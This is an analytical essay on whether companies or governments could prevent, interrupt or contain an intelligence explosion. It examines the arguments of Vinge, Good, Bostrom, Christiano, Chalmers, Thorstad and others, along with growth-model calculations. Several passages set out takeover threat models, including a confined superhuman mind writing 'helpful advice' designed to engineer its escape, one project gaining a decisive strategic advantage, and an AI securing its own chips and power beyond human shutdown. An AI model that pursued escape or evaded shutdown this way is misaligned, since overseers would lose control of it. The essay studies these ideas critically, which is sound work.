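# Could companies or governments restrain an intelligence explosion?

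## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which something more intelligent than humans starts to drive technological progress. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. He also described it as the point past which existing models of human affairs stop working, because the minds making the changes are no longer human.

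Some people who expect an intelligence explosion conclude that companies and governments could do nothing about it. They think it would come too fast and with too little warning, and that the resulting machines would be too capable for anyone to control. This conclusion means that companies and governments could not prevent the explosion from starting, stop it partway, or keep control of what it produces. An argument that rules out one of these may not rule out the others.

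### Vinge's three arguments

Vinge made his case in two slightly different texts from the same year. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA symposium, he begins by asking whether people can avoid progress toward superhuman intelligence and, if they can't, whether they can guide events well enough to survive. He revised the text for the magazine *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* (1993). Both versions contain three arguments against the hope of control, which are easy to confuse with one another.

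Vinge wrote that "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that rivalry would defeat prevention, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. That reasoning works well against a ban in one country, whose rivals carry on, but less well against the case Vinge picked, where all governments are afraid at once. The "someone else" then has to be a government that cheats or a group that no government can find, and Vinge didn't discuss how likely either would be.

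Vinge meant the "if" in his sentence seriously. He allowed that nature might prevent the Singularity, though he doubted that people could. Some researchers at the time suspected that the human brain might be as much as ten orders of magnitude more powerful than the largest computers of 1992. In that case, Vinge thought, nobody could automate the design work that further hardware progress required, so progress would level off and the Singularity might never come. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) later worked through futures in which the necessary software never arrives, though he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

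Vinge based his argument about speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt, but often only as quickly as natural selection can test changes on living bodies. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that greater minds would run such simulations faster still, and would work on creating even more intelligent minds on an even shorter time scale. He called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He also expected the start to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who would think they were only tweaking some parameters. He admitted that he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two later, or a day or two later.

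The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, so a single afternoon gives the prisoner centuries to compose "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. This works only if the masters read the advice and act on it. Vinge called a mind of this kind, human in quality but very fast, weakly superhuman. He thought the better guide to the future was strong superhumanity, a difference in quality like the one between a dog and a person, which would presumably make confinement even harder.

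He also considered building rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

Only the arguments about speed and confinement rest entirely on what superhuman minds would be like, whoever builds them. The argument about prevention rests on how people behave, and it would apply equally to any technology that gives its owner an edge. Vinge more or less acknowledged this when he attributed the Singularity's coming to "humans' natural competitiveness" and the possibilities inherent in technology. His answer about built-in rules relies on both kinds of reasoning, since the safe machine loses out only where somebody prefers the unsafe one. So when a writer claims that the Singularity would by its very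 nature make opposition irrelevant, part of the claim is a forecast about how rivals will behave. Evidence for that part has to come from the conduct of companies and states, not from reasoning about superintelligence.

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but he thought people could influence how it unfolds. He wrote that "we are the initiators", that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less harmful. He granted that the right nudge may be hard to recognize. As an alternative to AI, he explored intelligence amplification, meaning tools and networks that raise human ability. He had hoped to find it clearly safer than AI, but ended up sure of little more than that it deserved consideration.

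"Restraint" here means any deliberate attempt by a company or government to prevent, slow, stop or redirect AI development. By this definition, Vinge's concession accepts that one kind of restraint, redirection, might work. That is hard to reconcile with what he says about competition, because steering toward a safer version usually means giving something up, and actors who always take the quickest advantage would not do that.

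### Good's argument and some definitions

The mechanism behind Vinge's runaway is older than his essay. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, goes back to the computer pioneer Alan Turing. In 1951, Turing thought that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The British statistician I. J. Good had a version of the argument by 1959 and gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many later writers date to 1965.

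Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would stay the same size or come at a rising pace. The machine might improve on itself by a tenth, its successor by a hundredth, and so on toward a ceiling, or each round of design might take longer than the last. Good gives no rates or time scale in this passage, so we can't infer from the argument alone whether the explosion would take an afternoon or a century.

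I. J. Good also drew a different conclusion from the one people now associate with him. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition leaves open whether people could control the machine. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

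Some later writers, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), use Good's term "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, which leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. It helps to distinguish the terms, because the Singularity concerns who drives progress and whether the old models still apply, while an intelligence explosion concerns the pace of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. An explosion in that sense could end before it led to a Singularity, and slower progress could also lead to one.

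The usual mechanism of an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. The transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called the "takeoff", and its length matters a good deal. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff of a few days or hours from a soft one of years, and thought a soft one might leave time to plan and to build goodwill with the new entities. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he described a hard takeoff as taking under 100 hours, without obvious precursors. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it was quite possibly impossible to plan for rationally.

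Vinge nevertheless leaned toward a hard takeoff. In an article that Gizmodo excerpted, he imagined a research group trying variants of a general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. He based this on how fast malicious software such as the Slammer computer worm spreads, and again on the rise of humans. These comparisons are suggestive but offer little support. Even on Vinge's view, the case that people would be helpless weakens as the takeoff gets longer.

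### The claim as four premises

With these terms in hand, the claim comes apart into four premises. A given writer may hold some of them and reject the others.

1. **Speed exceeds response time.** An institution's response time is the time it needs to notice a change, decide what to do and make the decision take effect. An intelligence explosion would run its course in less.
2. **The onset gives too little warning.** The explosion would begin with a discontinuity, a jump in capability well above what the previous trend predicted, so institutions could not start responding early.
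3. **Nobody could restrain the resulting systems.** They would be able to get around any confinement, rule or shutdown that humans devised.
4. **Nobody can hold back beforehand.** Competition would push some company or state to go ahead, whatever the others decided.

The premises about speed and warning belong together, and a little notation makes it plain why. Call the warning that an institution gets before the explosion starts W. Call the time from the start until the systems are beyond anyone's control T, and the institution's response time R. The institution acts in time if

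W + T > R

and acts too late if the sum falls short of R. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explosion takes six months and that a legislature needs two years to pass a law and enforce it. With no warning, the legislature is eighteen months late. With two years of clear warning it has six months to spare, although the explosion itself is exactly as fast as before. A company that can switch off its own training run in a day is in time either way, if it wants to be.

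So response times differ among companies and governments, and the claim may be true of a parliament but false of a chief executive. R can also change, because a government that has already passed a law with a built-in trigger can respond much faster than one that has yet to draft the law.

The premise about holding back is the one that matters for preventing an explosion altogether. The other three premises could all be true and prevention could still succeed, because if nobody starts an explosion, its speed doesn't matter and its products never need guarding. Lack of warning does make prevention harder, though. Developers who can't tell which experiment will set off the explosion can't stop just before it. They would have to stop much earlier and give up much more, and an agreement to do that is harder to reach.

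Interrupting an explosion means slowing or stopping it once it is under way. To show that this is impossible, one needs speed and lack of warning together, as the inequality makes clear. One also needs the premise that nobody could restrain the resulting systems, because lateness is fatal only if it is irreversible. A government that turns up late to a pile of powerful but controllable machines can still turn them off. (Rivalry might also wreck an interruption for which there was plenty of time, if each side waited for the other to go first.)

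Restraining the systems that an intelligence explosion produces is another separate problem, and whether it is hopeless depends only on the third premise, not on the speed of the explosion. If a mind can talk its way out of any confinement, it can do so whether it took forty years or forty hours to develop. A very fast explosion might still end in systems that are docile in Good's sense.

### Opposite conclusions from the same idea

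The best-known enthusiast is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he reaffirmed both dates in 2024. He argues that the Singularity is inevitable because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, people use each generation of technology to build the next, so measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially. His charts show this growth continuing through wars and depressions, which suggests that the decisions of any one company or government would barely affect the trend. Kurzweil also argued against deliberately abandoning whole fields of technology. He said that people would lose the benefits, that only a totalitarian state could enforce the ban, and that less responsible people would continue the work underground.

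Kurzweil, however, bases the Singularity's inevitability on a curve that anyone can plot decades ahead, which also gives decades of warning. Vinge pointed to him when discussing the soft takeoff. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on the premise that nobody can hold back, but not on a sudden onset or a runaway that outpaces every institution. If that premise fails, a gradual and widely predicted Singularity should be among the easier kinds to resist.

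In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young enthusiast, held that humanity could not avoid the Singularity, that its coming was a good thing, and that attempts to hold it off would only raise the chance of extinction. He later became one of the most prominent people warning about AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, also begins with Good's self-improving machines, but they wrote it on behalf of an institute whose purpose is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

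Both positions include a belief in a runaway intelligence explosion. They differ on whether the outcome is welcome and whether anything people do beforehand can change it. Someone who accepts the premises about speed, warning and control, and also believes that nobody can hold back, can only hope or celebrate. Without that last belief, the same three premises become an argument for early restraint, because nobody could act once the explosion had started.

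Chan and his co-authors take roughly this second view, but much more cautiously. The group of more than twenty includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They consider the evidence that automated AI research could trigger an explosion preliminary and mixed. They expect progress to outpace "normal policymaking", but that leaves room for measures that governments prepare in advance and activate as evidence comes in. In their growth calculation, the pace of AI progress takes about a year and a half to rise tenfold, far longer than Vinge's 100 hours.

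They want companies to report figures that would help detect the start of an intelligence explosion, so they evidently think it might be detectable, though they concede that nobody has yet defined exactly what would count as one. They fear that humans could lose control of the resulting systems, but they don't treat this as certain. They also ask policymakers for ways to pace and constrain the automation of AI research, which would make little sense if competition had already ruled out restraint. Their last sentence reads, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." This is a hedged warning about what happens after the start, and it gives no reason to think that the window is closed now.

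## Arguments from speed, sudden onset and superior ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the premise about speed its best-known defence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long it would take to get from human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones, and he pictured the answer as a fraction. On top is optimization power, the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Underneath is recalcitrance, the amount of effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, restates the model in order to attack it:

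rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom expected design effort, the top of the fraction, to grow once the system helps with its own design. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, describes a "crossover" after which most of the inputs to further growth come from the AI itself. From then on, a smarter system contributes more design effort, which makes it smarter still. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but exponential growth can be quite slow. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

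Bostrom got a much steeper curve by supposing that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in inverse proportion to its intelligence. Write I for intelligence, starting at 1. Let the human designers contribute a steady effort of 1 and the system an effort equal to I. Then

dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I

where k has the value at which the humans working alone would double I every 18 months. This reproduces the figures that Thorstad gives for Bostrom's model: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is up a thousandfold shortly before month 18, and goes to infinity at month 18. Physics rules out the infinity, of course, so the equation must stop describing anything real at some earlier point.

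The equation also helps explain why people think opposition would come too late. If all the human designers walk out at the start, the 1 disappears and half the design effort is lost, yet the infinite point only moves from month 18 to about month 26. But the equation has no term for chips or electricity. Taking those away raises the recalcitrance, and a system without power doesn't improve at all.

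### How long a takeoff leaves to act

Bostrom classed takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). A slow takeoff would leave time to create laws, treaties and institutions and to correct mistakes in them. In a moderate takeoff, people could use the ones they already had, and a government might pass an emergency law, but it could hardly negotiate a treaty with inspections from scratch. In a fast takeoff, almost everything would depend on decisions made beforehand.

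Bostrom thought that a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely. That forecast covers both a takeoff lasting three hours and one lasting three years, so it doesn't establish whether anyone would have time to intervene. A company that needs a day to shut down its own computers could act during the three-year takeoff but would be too late in the three-hour one.

Bostrom argued that on these timescales a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to override all rivals and institutions. If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes long before the runner-up begins. In a thirty-year takeoff, the two projects would overlap for nearly the whole period, and a six-month lead may not count for much. A decisive strategic advantage would allow the project or its AI to establish what Bostrom called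 a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Turning a lead in intelligence into a lead in power also takes time. When a company's system pulls ahead, the police can still act against the company's premises, staff and bank accounts. Bostrom's argument works only if this conversion is about as fast as the takeoff, and his fraction doesn't measure how fast it would be.

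Bostrom himself didn't treat policy as futile. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) identifies which considerations should carry extra weight in long-term AI policy if superintelligence is a real prospect.

### One runaway project or many firms

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over the idea of a single runaway project in blog posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) Robin Hanson, an economist, asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

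The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about where computing was going, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed without displacing much. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to develop the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this view to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads.

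Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in the feedback loop, specifically how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement and how much each win helps with the next one. Unlike an engineer who builds a better computer mouse, an AI that redesigns itself changes the mind doing the designing. He took the human brain as his precedent for a real takeover. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

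Both arguments rely on very few cases. One is Engelbart's failure, but he ran out of money. The other is the rise of humans, who succeeded among animals that had no institutions and no idea what was happening.

Hanson's list of the factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead is more useful than either precedent. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards or need inputs from each other, and when the authorities stop anyone from winning too much. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added, among other factors, how well and how fast outsiders can monitor competitors and enforce limits on them. Although they disagreed about nearly everything else, both counted deliberate restraint among the factors that could affect the outcome.

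If the gains are spread over many firms, institutions have more evidence to act on. A government can track the firms' product sales, hiring, chip purchases and electricity contracts. Some accidents will also happen in public while the systems are still fairly weak. A closed project like UberTool gives off far fewer signals, and the first clear one might not come until the project has finished.

Many firms are also harder to stop than one. A government may be able to stop a single project with one order to its board, but to stop fifty it has to reach all of them, probably in several countries. The leaks that Hanson welcomed make this harder, because firms can copy what the leader has learned, so stopping the leader may do little more than put another firm in its place. A government would probably find it easiest to restrain many firms that all depend on a few suppliers, and hardest to restrain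 a hidden project that already has everything it needs.

### Smooth progress that is still too fast

The premise about warning assumes a discontinuity. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the standard argument against expecting one. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would have economic and military effects almost as large, so on this view weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive.

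Christiano called this a slow takeoff and gave it a testable definition: there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the quickest past doubling that Christiano lists in *Hyperbolic growth* took 15 years, ending in 1975.

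He thought that history supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for cases where output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a possible case around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, but the records are too sparse to be sure.

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that every powerful system will have a precursor with nearly all of its technology, but denied that the precursor must have nearly all of its effect. He noted that about an hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction, there was a pile of uranium that almost did. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from adding much to world output. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval and manufacturing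 account for most of the delay.

This is a good reply to a definition based on output, but an odd one from somebody who thinks institutions are helpless. In Yudkowsky's story, regulators hold back AI quite effectively in medicine and transport. They fail because the dangerous work happens in a laboratory they aren't watching. That oversight could be fatal, but governments can correct mistakes about where to look.

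Smooth progress can still look sudden. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, gives an example in which AI output is simply added to human output and triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at 1.2, then over four years AI output climbs to about 100 and the total goes from about 101 to 200. In the fifth year AI output reaches 300 and the total doubles again, to 400. This growth pattern is right on the border of Christiano's definition.

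If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only 12.5 and the total is an eighth higher than it was without AI. A year later AI output is 125 and the total has doubled. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, so the trend is visible in the AI figures from the beginning, but almost nothing shows in the world economy until the last year. The commenter had given fast takeoff, as defined, a 30% chance in the original essay and had since moved to 40–50%.

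In the notation used earlier, continuity gives institutions more warning, W, but does not lengthen T, the time from the start of the explosion until nobody can control the systems. The warning also helps only if people use it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a world that must deal with a series of challenges far faster than its institutions were built to, and warns that some of the solutions are feasible only if people start on them beforehand. If Christiano's argument is right, nobody could claim that the explosion was impossible to foresee, but a parliament might still fail to keep up with it.

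### Chalmers and the defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, dealt with opposition more directly than any of these writers, because he built it into the argument. He distinguished three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs as follows:

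1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

He defined his timescales cautiously, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. The argument would therefore be sound even if each step took a generation.

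These arguments depend mostly on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 rounds, intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold. This would take less than a year if each round took a week, but almost a century if each round took two years. From the thesis alone, we can infer where the process is heading but very little about how long it will take.

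For speed, Chalmers turned to a separate idea that he called the speed explosion. In a version that Yudkowsky gave in 1996, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. When the researchers are themselves running on computers, the next doubling takes one year of ordinary time, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

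An institution that needs six months to respond can keep up with the early rounds but not the later ones. Its best opportunity to act is therefore at the beginning, when the least evidence is available. But the calculation holds only if each round takes half as long as the one before, including the time needed to make new chips.

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and he expected defeaters in general to be a more serious obstacle than any limit on intelligence itself. He also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters.

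Chalmers wrote that active prevention was entirely possible, but that it might not succeed indefinitely. A ban that held for forty years and then collapsed would fail that standard, yet it would still have been a very successful restraint. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that their government wouldn't try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Like Vinge's, their reason was about rivals and not about what an intelligence explosion is like.

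This argument doesn't support the claim that a singularity would by its very nature make opposition irrelevant. Its conclusion holds only if nobody actively prevents a singularity, so it can't also show that active prevention is hopeless. Chalmers made this point when he wrote that considerations internal to AI can't exclude defeaters, such as active prevention.

Chalmers considered the rejoinder that a single AI+ that greatly values creating its own successors might be enough to make the rest of the explosion inevitable. He thought this might be correct if such a system were the first AI+, but otherwise other AI+ systems might control it. The order in which systems appear and the goals their makers give them would then matter a good deal, and people still have some say in both at that stage.

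### Doubts about the growth itself

Thorstad disputes that machines would quickly go far beyond human-level intelligence once they reached it, though he doesn't dispute that they may reach it. A full intelligence explosion requires rapid growth that lasts through many orders of magnitude, but many things grow rapidly for a while and then stop. He cites a famous 1960 model in which world population reached infinity by 2026.

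He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first, and this would also be true for artificial researchers. Exponential increases in computing power have also brought only roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

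This also weakens Bostrom's model, which based its falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. Bostrom assumed that capacity had doubled every 18 months under a roughly constant research effort, but the effort behind progress in chips grew enormously, so recalcitrance was rising. Thorstad finds that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one observation, that the modest gap between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. That observation comes from near the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design computers.

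Chalmers anticipated some of these objections. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of intelligence. He took diminishing returns more seriously, but pointed out that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

Another reply starts from one of Thorstad's own examples. He notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. That limit is a strong objection to predictions of godlike machines within days. But legislatures would still face a decade of progress in a year, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion in the sense that Chan and colleagues use. Thorstad makes a strong case that Bostrom and Chalmers haven't established the extreme version,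 but the premise about speed can hold with a much smaller acceleration.

AI researcher Toby Walsh reached a similar view in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Writing in the mid-2010s, he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth in intelligence. He argued that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, and he saw no reason to think that the human level is a tipping point. Gains may also shrink. If a system first improves by half and each later gain is half the size of the one before, it never gets beyond double its original intelligence. He added that some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing would do little to solve them.

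Walsh thought one of his best arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how you learn. He observed that deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but that people had worked hard for each advance and the algorithms hadn't improved themselves. This was a fair description of the field when he wrote it, but it has aged less well than his other points because AI companies now use their systems for part of the work of improving AI. How much this speeds up progress is an empirical question.

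A gradual arrival of superhuman systems would weaken the premise about speed, but Walsh doesn't rebut the premise about control. People would have decades to prepare, but they might still be unable to restrain the machines.

### Does greater intelligence put a system beyond restraint?

Writers usually support the premise about control with a comparison. Chalmers uses a mouse, and Vinge uses rabbits and a prisoner who outthinks the guards. Humans do dominate mice, but they never depended on mice for food, air and shelter. An AI system starts out in a building that somebody owns, on chips that somebody bought, with electricity that somebody can cut off. The comparison with mice therefore leaves out the one advantage the weaker party has at the start, which is control over what the stronger party needs to keep running.

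One question is what "more intelligent" includes. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, and it also shows how to do without a general notion of intelligence. The argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and another that rises with it. Chalmers says it is a substantive question whether other abilities do rise with it, and he names the capacity to take over the world as one of those we care about. A system might, for example, become superb at designing AI but remain mediocre at politics.

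The system would also have to be trying to escape restraint, or at least pursuing something that restraint gets in the way of. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) begins the case for catastrophe with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. This doesn't follow from intelligence alone, so Katja Grace lists other reasons to believe it, such as the economic value of goal-directed behaviour.

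Even if a system has both the broad ability and the motive, it still depends on physical supplies. To conclude that nobody can restrain it, we must also assume that before people decide to act, this dependence ends or they lose the ability to exploit it.

Restraint could end if the system, or whoever is using it, gets a supply of hardware and energy that no opponent controls. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits apply to building such a supply. Better hardware requires mines, factories, capital equipment and a great deal of energy. A power station takes years to build, even if a mind might in principle become superhuman in an afternoon. Clever planning can shorten the work, but Thorstad finds it implausible that every part of it could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

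There is a good answer to this. The explosion may not need new factories at all, because better software could make much more of the chips that already exist. In that case construction times wouldn't slow it down. But the old chips need electricity just as the new ones would. Long construction times put a limit on how fast the system can grow, whereas control of the existing supply lets people stop it, and the software argument gets around only the limit on growth. (Governments can use hardware to enforce rules for much the same reason.)

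An AI system's dependence on people can also stop being a useful restraint while people still control what it needs. They must notice that something is wrong, agree on it, and be willing to accept the consequences of switching the system off. Modern societies have complete physical control over their banks and hospitals but couldn't close them for a month without terrible harm. If an AI system came to run payments, logistics and defence, its owners might still be able to switch it off, but not without intolerable harm. The owners may also not want to switch it off. A government that wants to stop a company's system has to deal with the company first, and the company may very much want to keep it running.

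People trying to restrain an AI system may have help from other AI systems. Chalmers allowed that AI+ systems might control one another, and in Hanson's world of many competing firms there would be other systems of nearly the same ability. The system would then face a government with capable AI of its own. A decisive strategic advantage rules out this kind of restraint by definition, so the premise about control is stronger if Bostrom is right about single projects than if Hanson is right about competing firms. Other AI systems would help only if they were trustworthy, which may be as hard to ensure as restraint.

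We should therefore read T as the length of time people remain able and willing to withdraw what the systems need. A rise in intelligence is only one thing that can end that period. A company that puts its AI in charge of the AI's own power and chip supply shortens T immediately, even if the AI hasn't become any more intelligent.

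## What growth models say about how fast an explosion could be

Bostrom, Chalmers and their critics argued mostly from general principles and the history of computing. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure how AI progress responds to research effort, to calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI systems did the research. Their data are poor, but their results give rough numbers for the premise about speed.

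### The standard equation

Most of these calculations start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. Researchers often measure A by how little compute (computing hardware and its running time) a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's, A has tripled. E is effective research labour, the combined research work of people and machines.

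The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage increase shrinks as A grows.

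As long as humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E depends on A. Suppose an improvement halves the compute it takes to run an AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, so E doubles when A doubles. Chan and his co-authors also consider improvements that make the AI researchers more capable rather than cheaper. E is still proportional to A if the effective number of researchers rises in step with their capability, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Writing E = kA gives

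dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the "returns to research effort", or r. If r is above 1, λ is greater than β, so the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

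For their example, they use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. For the pace to rise tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine:

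4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Now take λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, a pair of values invented here to show the other side of the threshold. (The arithmetic is not from Chan and colleagues.) In this case r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.149, times as long as the one before. The same nine doublings take

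4.5 × (1.149^9 − 1) / (1.149 − 1) ≈ 75 months

| Doubling of software quality | Months, with r ≈ 1.39 | Months, with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 75 |

Even in the slowing case, software becomes 512 times better in a little over six years, so a value of r below 1 rules out a runaway but still allows a great deal of change.

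In the accelerating case, the early doublings take most of the time. After ten and a half months, A has doubled only three times, and the pace of doubling is a little over twice what it was at the start. The other six doublings take less than seven months. A reaches infinity at about month 19, similar to the result from Bostrom's equation, which reached infinity at month 18.

### How well anyone knows r

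The values of λ and β in the 17-month example are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. The estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are very wide. For language models the interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, so those estimates leave open whether full automation would lead to an explosion or a slowdown.

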